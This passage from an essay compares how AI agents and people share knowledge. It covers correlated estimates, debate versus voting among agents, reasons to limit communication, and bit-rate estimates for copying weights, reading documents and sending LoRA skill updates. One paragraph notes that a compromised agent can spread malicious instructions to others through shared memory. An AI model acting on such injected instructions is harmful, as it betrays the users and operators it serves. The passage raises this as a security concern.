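A similar loss affects estimates of a quantity. If n people make estimates with the same variance σ² and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the variance of their average is:

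σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Averaging 100 estimates cuts the variance to a hundredth if the estimates are uncorrelated, but only to about half if their correlation is 0.5. That is about as much as averaging two independent estimates would cut it, and adding a million more equally correlated estimates would hardly reduce it further.

Jan Lorenz and colleagues observed the human version in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They asked 144 students to estimate quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, and let them revise their answers over five rounds. Some students saw other people's answers between rounds, and others didn't. Seeing the answers made the students more confident. It also made their estimates more alike without making the group's average reliably more accurate, so their agreement was a misleading sign of accuracy.

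AI agents can waste effort on agreement in much the same way. *Debate or Vote*, by Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li (2025), compared agents that debated their answers with agents that answered separately and voted. On seven benchmarks, voting alone accounted for most of the gains that other researchers had credited to debate. In their mathematical model, debate corrects agents no more often, on average, than it misleads them, so an agent that starts with a 60 per cent chance of being right still has a 60 per cent chance afterwards.

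The results probably differ from those of Park and colleagues mostly because of how well agents could check each other's work. Agents packing shapes could run a teammate's program and see its score, while agents debating a question could judge an answer only by how convincing it sounded. When a wrong idea spreads as easily as a right one, a better communication channel mainly makes the group agree sooner.

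Agents may need each other's information, so avoiding all influence isn't a solution. 冷眸 describes an experiment by Anthropic in which each agent in a group held only part of the evidence. At best, the groups chose the right option about 85 per cent of the time, less often than a single agent with all the evidence. Making the agents more sceptical suppressed correct objections, while keeping them open made them easier to manipulate.

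Copies of one model may have less independence to lose by communicating than people do. They tend to make similar choices even without talking, so a hundred copies could be worth far fewer than a hundred independent judges. Communication would then do less additional harm, but a team would need another source of variety, such as different data, tools or starting ideas.

Park and colleagues built this kind of variety into their teams. Each agent had to claim an approach no other agent had claimed. It could adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then had to keep one meaningful difference. The strongest evidence that communication helps therefore comes from agents with rules against copying one another too readily. The researchers didn't test the same teams without these rules, so it is unknown how much the rules contributed.

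### Would a capable system limit itself?

Even with unlimited links, a group of agents would have a reason to limit what each one reads, because faster links deliver messages sooner without reducing the number to read. Suppose 1,000 agents each write a 100-token message every minute. If every agent reads every message, each processes about 100,000 tokens a minute, and the group processes about 100 million. With 10,000 agents, the group's total would be 100 times higher.

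*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a design in which each agent takes in a fixed number of messages at a time, however many agents are writing. Its designers tested it with up to 128 agents. A search program favours messages that other agents have already built on. This should help agents find useful work, but it could also favour ideas that became popular early, so some agents might do better if they deliberately read unpopular messages.

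Designers also limit communication within a single model. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in 2025, lets each token draw on about 2,000 selected earlier tokens instead of all of them. This saves a lot of computation on long texts, with little loss of accuracy. The smaller caches that agents exchanged in LatentMAS also reduced traffic without much loss. Both methods base the selection on the text, so the model can still use almost any earlier part of it.

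Limiting when agents communicate can protect their independence. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (2018), Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer asked groups of three people to find the shortest route through a set of points. In some groups, members never saw each other's routes. In others, they saw them after every round or only now and then. People who always saw each other's routes found shorter routes on average than people who worked alone, but found the shortest one less often. The groups with occasional contact did well on both measures. An AI system could easily copy this arrangement by running agents separately and opening a shared directory to them every few hours.

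Security is another reason to limit communication. 虎嗅网 warns that a single compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to others through shared memory. Keeping some agents separate would slow the spread and leave unaffected agents that could notice the problem. It would also delay the spread of good ideas, so the right amount of separation depends on how well agents can check what they receive.

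A capable system would therefore probably restrict its own communication, but it would have little reason to make its links slow. With fast links, it can hold messages back, compress them or keep some agents apart, and can stop doing so when a task requires a full exchange. People don't have that choice because they have no faster channel. None of the experiments suggests that the best limit is near 10 bits per second, and some suggest that it changes during a single task.

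## How much more efficiently could AI systems share knowledge than people do?

AI systems can share some things billions of times faster than people can, and others hardly any faster. The difference depends on whether they share all of a model's knowledge, a document or a single skill, and on whether the receiver keeps the knowledge it already had. The estimates below assume that a data-centre link carries 400 billion bits per second and that a person takes in 10 bits per second, except when reading.

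### Copying everything a model knows

Suppose a model has a trillion weights of 8 bits each. Its file is 8 trillion bits long, which takes 20 seconds to send over the link. A person would need about 25,000 years to take in as many bits:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ (4 × 10¹¹ bits/s) = 20 s

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ (10 bits/s) = 8 × 10¹¹ s ≈ 25,000 years

The channel between AI systems is 40 billion times as fast as the one between people, or between 8 billion and 80 billion times as fast if people take in 5 to 50 bits per second. This ratio is the same for any file, because the file's size cancels out. It compares the speeds of the two channels and doesn't measure how much either receiver learns.

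Weights also take up more storage than the knowledge in them requires. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random sequences of tokens. These have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The number of bits it has stored can be calculated from how much its predictions improve. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the storage per weight from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Allen-Zhu (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested simple facts, such as the capital of a country, and found that models stored 2 bits of knowledge per weight, even when each weight took up only 8 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight.

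By these estimates, the trillion-weight model could hold 2 to 4 trillion bits of knowledge, which lowers the ratio to between 10 and 20 billion. This is a large extrapolation, because the biggest model in Morris and colleagues' table of capacities had only about 7 million weights. Capacity is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. When the researchers trained models on real text, those that reached capacity began to replace memorised details with general patterns, which are more useful but harder to count.

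A bigger problem with the comparison is that nobody has trillions of bits to pass on. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would learn about 30 billion bits. A model with 8 to 15 billion weights could hold that much, and one with a trillion could hold roughly 70 to 130 times as much. The two counts don't cover quite the same things, though, because the human figure leaves out skills such as most of the fine control in a surgeon's hands.

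The brain's connections give a much higher upper limit on how much it stores. Zheng and Meister estimate that describing the strengths of all 100 trillion connections would take 500 trillion bits, which they consider a vast overestimate. The link could still carry that description in 21 minutes. People can't copy their brains because nobody can read out the connections or build them into another brain.

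Copying a model also overwrites what the receiving computer had before, so the closest human equivalent is raising and educating a new person. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, says this usually takes two to three decades before the person can do productive work, and puts the cost of the first 18 years in the United States at $216,000 to $252,000. Copying a model in 20 seconds is 30 to 50 million times faster. That is probably a better estimate of the advantage than 40 billion, although it leaves out the time needed to train the original model.

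### Reading a document

Reading a document adds to what the reader knows instead of replacing it. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues described earlier, a small model read about 332 tokens in 32 milliseconds, or roughly 10,000 tokens per second. If a token averages four characters and each character carries one bit, that is about 40,000 bits per second. People read at 28 to 45 bits per second, so the model was about 900 to 1,400 times faster.

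Reading speed varies with the model, the chips and the length of the text. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per second, or 90 to 14,000 times a person's reading speed. At those speeds, a model would read a million-word surgical textbook in 12 seconds to 21 minutes, if its context could hold the whole book. A person would need 31 to 50 hours. The link could deliver the book in a fraction of a millisecond, so a faster link would make no practical difference.

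A person who finishes the book will remember some of it next month, while the model loses it when its context is cleared. Storing the knowledge more permanently can be quick. Doc-to-LoRA took about 0.2 seconds per document once its second network was trained, but it was tested on texts much shorter than a million-word book.

AI systems might communicate faster if they exchanged internal states instead of text. A large transatlantic cable carries about 200 trillion bits per second, 20 trillion times the human rate. An informal estimate on an AI forum puts the usable rate far lower, perhaps in the millions of bits per second, because the receiver has to process what arrives and may not be able to use another model's internal states. At a million bits per second, AI systems would still communicate 100,000 times faster than people, though this figure is a guess.

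### Passing on one skill

When two computers run the same model, one can send the other a skill as a change to the weights. The usual format is a LoRA, which stores the change in two thin grids of numbers. The width of these grids is called the *rank*, and a higher rank means more numbers to send. For the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, even a rank-1 LoRA has about 3 million numbers.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made the change far smaller by fixing nearly everything in advance. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces each grid of weights W with:

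W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the main directions in which W already acts, so the receiver can calculate them from its own weights. The grids P₁, P₂ and so on are random but fixed, and both computers need the same ones. Training sets only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. Every layer can share these numbers, so a few of them can change how the whole model behaves.

With 13 of these numbers, the score of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights rose from 76 to 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

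The table compares this update with larger ones. It assumes 16 bits per number except in the compressed row, which is explained below.

| Update | Numbers | Bits | Time over the link | Time at 10 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLoRA, smallest useful maths update | 13 | 208 | half a nanosecond | 21 seconds |
| TinyLoRA, larger maths update | 196 | 3,136 | 8 nanoseconds | 5 minutes |
| LoRA of rank 16, compressed | about 40 million | 17–42 million | 0.04–0.1 milliseconds | 19–48 days |
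| LoRA of rank 1 | 3 million | 48 million | 0.12 milliseconds | 8 weeks |
| LoRA of rank 32 | 81 million | 1.3 billion | 3 milliseconds | 4 years |

A person could therefore take in 208 bits, the size of the smallest update, in 21 seconds. By Hinton's estimate, that is about two sentences, which is far too little to teach maths to a model that doesn't know any. Morris and colleagues suspect that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. This fits another of their experiments, in which the same model scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K before any training. Part of the original 15-point gain may therefore have come from how the researchers posed the questions or read the answers. But an update of 13 numbers also raised the model's average on six maths tests, most of them harder than GSM8K, from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, so a change of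 style can improve scores substantially.

The same trick works poorly on other models. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) trained models from four families by adjusting very few numbers. On a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.9 percentage points with four numbers, 16.9 with 256, and 28.5 with a LoRA of 81 million numbers. With up to four numbers, the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models gained at most 1.9 points. A tiny message seems to work only if the receiver can nearly do the task already. AI systems have little advantage here, because people can send such messages too. A teacher may raise a good student's marks by taking a few seconds to tell them to write out every step.

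New facts need more room. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained LoRAs to memorise random sequences and found they could store 2.0 to 3.4 bits per number. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also finds that a LoRA's capacity is limited and rises with its rank. If Tan and colleagues' figures hold for much larger LoRAs than they tested, one with 81 million numbers could store 160 to 280 million bits, about as much as a person could take in during six to ten months without sleep.

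The size of an update also depends on how the sender learned. Morris and colleagues got their smallest updates from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries to answer questions and the training program rewards correct answers. Training the model to imitate worked solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. But the smallest updates are a poor guide to how much data it takes to send facts, because imitation is better for storing facts. When Tan and colleagues hid two-digit secrets in the training answers, a LoRA trained by imitation stored 92 per cent of the secret bits. With reinforcement learning it stored none, because the model rarely guessed a secret and so almost never got a reward for one.

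Most of the bits in a LoRA are unnecessary for its task. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, compressed finished LoRAs and measured how few bits would keep 90 per cent of the improvement. For maths, one Qwen2.5 model needed 0.41 bits per number and the maths-specialised version of the same size needed 1.03, so teaching the same skill can take two and a half times as many bits for one model as for another of the same size. These rates give the 17 to 42 million bits in the table, assuming that a rank-16 LoRA has half as many numbers as the rank-32 one.

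Compression sometimes improved the result. David and colleagues trained one LoRA on maths problems paired with the wrong explanations, and it cut a model's GSM8K score from 77.6 to 23.7 per cent. After heavy compression, the same LoRA raised the score to 82.9 per cent. Much of the damage came from a few strong components of the update, which compression had weakened. The number of bits in an update can therefore be a misleading measure of how much useful knowledge it contains.

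Comparing the time each receiver needs avoids this problem. Suppose a person needs 10 to 1,000 hours of practice to learn a skill, and a computer needs one second to receive and load a LoRA. The computer is then 36,000 to 3.6 million times faster. Both inputs are illustrative. The comparison also assumes that someone has already trained the LoRA and that the receiver runs the model it was made for. A model with a different design would need its own training.

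### What others expect from faster sharing

Sotala, who also co-wrote the paper on merging minds discussed earlier, expected digital minds to share skills in self-contained modules. He cites an extreme case that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2004, in which a population of minds gets nearly all its skills from a few shared modules. *Parametric Skills* (2026) describes a modest version, in which an AI agent's skills are turned into LoRAs that users can add, remove or swap without changing the underlying model.

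Sotala also expected fewer misunderstandings, especially between copies, whose concepts would match. A digital mind could simulate how different receivers might interpret a message, then add the caveats they needed. But he pointed out that most of these advantages depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. If a skill depended on connections throughout a mind, there might be no separate module to send.

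In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a billion copies of an AI program regularly synchronising their databases, so that each knows everything the others learned in the past hour. He adds that this requires a standard format for memories, which the first brain emulations would lack.

A rough calculation suggests that storage would be a bigger problem than the link. If each copy learned 10 bits per second, and no two learned the same thing, together they would learn 36 trillion bits in an hour. Each copy could receive all of this in 90 seconds. But a model with a trillion weights can hold only 2 to 4 trillion bits, so the copies would learn about ten times that much in an hour. An ordinary database could easily store 36 trillion bits, or 4.5 terabytes, but the copies would then have to look things up instead of having them stored in their weights. If the copies learned much the same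 things, they would need less storage, but they would also have less to share.

Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI, applies the idea to companies in *What fully automated firms will look like*. A fully automated company could copy its best engineer any number of times, including the tacit knowledge that people struggle to teach. A central AI would send out specialised copies of itself and later absorb what they had learned. Patel expects such firms to grow much larger than today's, because much of the limit on a firm's size comes from the difficulty of coordinating people. He gives only a 25 per cent chance that they would work roughly this way.

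Patel's claim about copying follows from the figures above, if AI systems become as capable as he assumes. He also argues that general factual knowledge takes so little room that even specialised copies could keep most of it. The capacity estimates support this, since a human lifetime's learning would fill only about 1 per cent of a trillion-weight model.

Patel's claims about merging are less convincing. He expects copies to exchange internal states with practically no miscommunication and to preserve all their tacit knowledge. In the experiments described earlier, though, internal states often added little to what the receiver could work out for itself, and combining many separately trained updates weakened each of them. In a footnote, he considers the possibility that AI systems would be better off communicating in tokens, because tokens force the sender to compress information into insight.

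### When discovery costs more than sending

None of these ratios include the cost of discovering the knowledge or checking that it is right. If those steps take most of the time, faster communication will help only a little. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a program gains from extra processors, and the same reasoning applies here. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

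1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a research group spends 20 per cent of its time passing on knowledge and the rest on experiments. Even if communication became 40 billion times faster, the group would finish its work only 1.25 times as fast. If communication took up 90 per cent of its time, the same speedup would let the group work ten times as fast.

The small maths updates took far more work to find than to send. In Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments, a typical reinforcement learning run generated 101,000 answers, in the smallest cases to find just one to four numbers, which take up at most 64 bits. A student who spent five minutes on each problem would need more than 8,000 hours to produce as many answers. A more efficient search method overtook the original method's final score after about 2,000 answers, which is still far more work than sending 64 bits. On average, though, both methods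 improved the models by less than three points.

These problems also came with known answers, so checking them took almost no effort. To check a new surgical technique, someone might have to follow patients for years, and a faster communication link wouldn't shorten their recovery.

The usual reply is that cheap copying spreads the cost of discovery over many users. Patel argues that if thousands of copies share the cost of training, a company can afford to give them much deeper expertise than it would give one person. People spread the cost of discoveries too, by publishing them, but they still have to teach each learner. Suppose that finding and testing a technique costs $10 million, teaching it to one person costs $1,000, and loading it into one copy of a model costs a cent:

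| Number of users | Cost per person | Cost per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000.01 |
| 10,000 | $2,000 | $1,000.01 |
| 1 million | $1,010 | $10.01 |
| 1 billion | $1,000.01 | $0.02 |

With ten users, copying makes almost no difference to the cost per user, because nearly all the money goes on discovering the technique. With a million users, copying makes the technique about 100 times cheaper per user. The reply is therefore strongest for knowledge that many users need and that stays true for a long time, such as how to write software or read a scan. It is weakest for knowledge that matters in only one place or soon goes out of date, such as what a particular customer wants this week.

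Some checks also have to happen after the copying. Patel accepts that even a fully automated firm would need an outside measure of success, which in a market economy is profit and loss. A firm could give all its copies a new strategy within seconds but wait months to learn whether customers liked the result. If the strategy was bad, every copy would have been following it in the meantime. A company therefore has good reason to test a new skill on a few copies before giving it to a million, even though this delays the rest.
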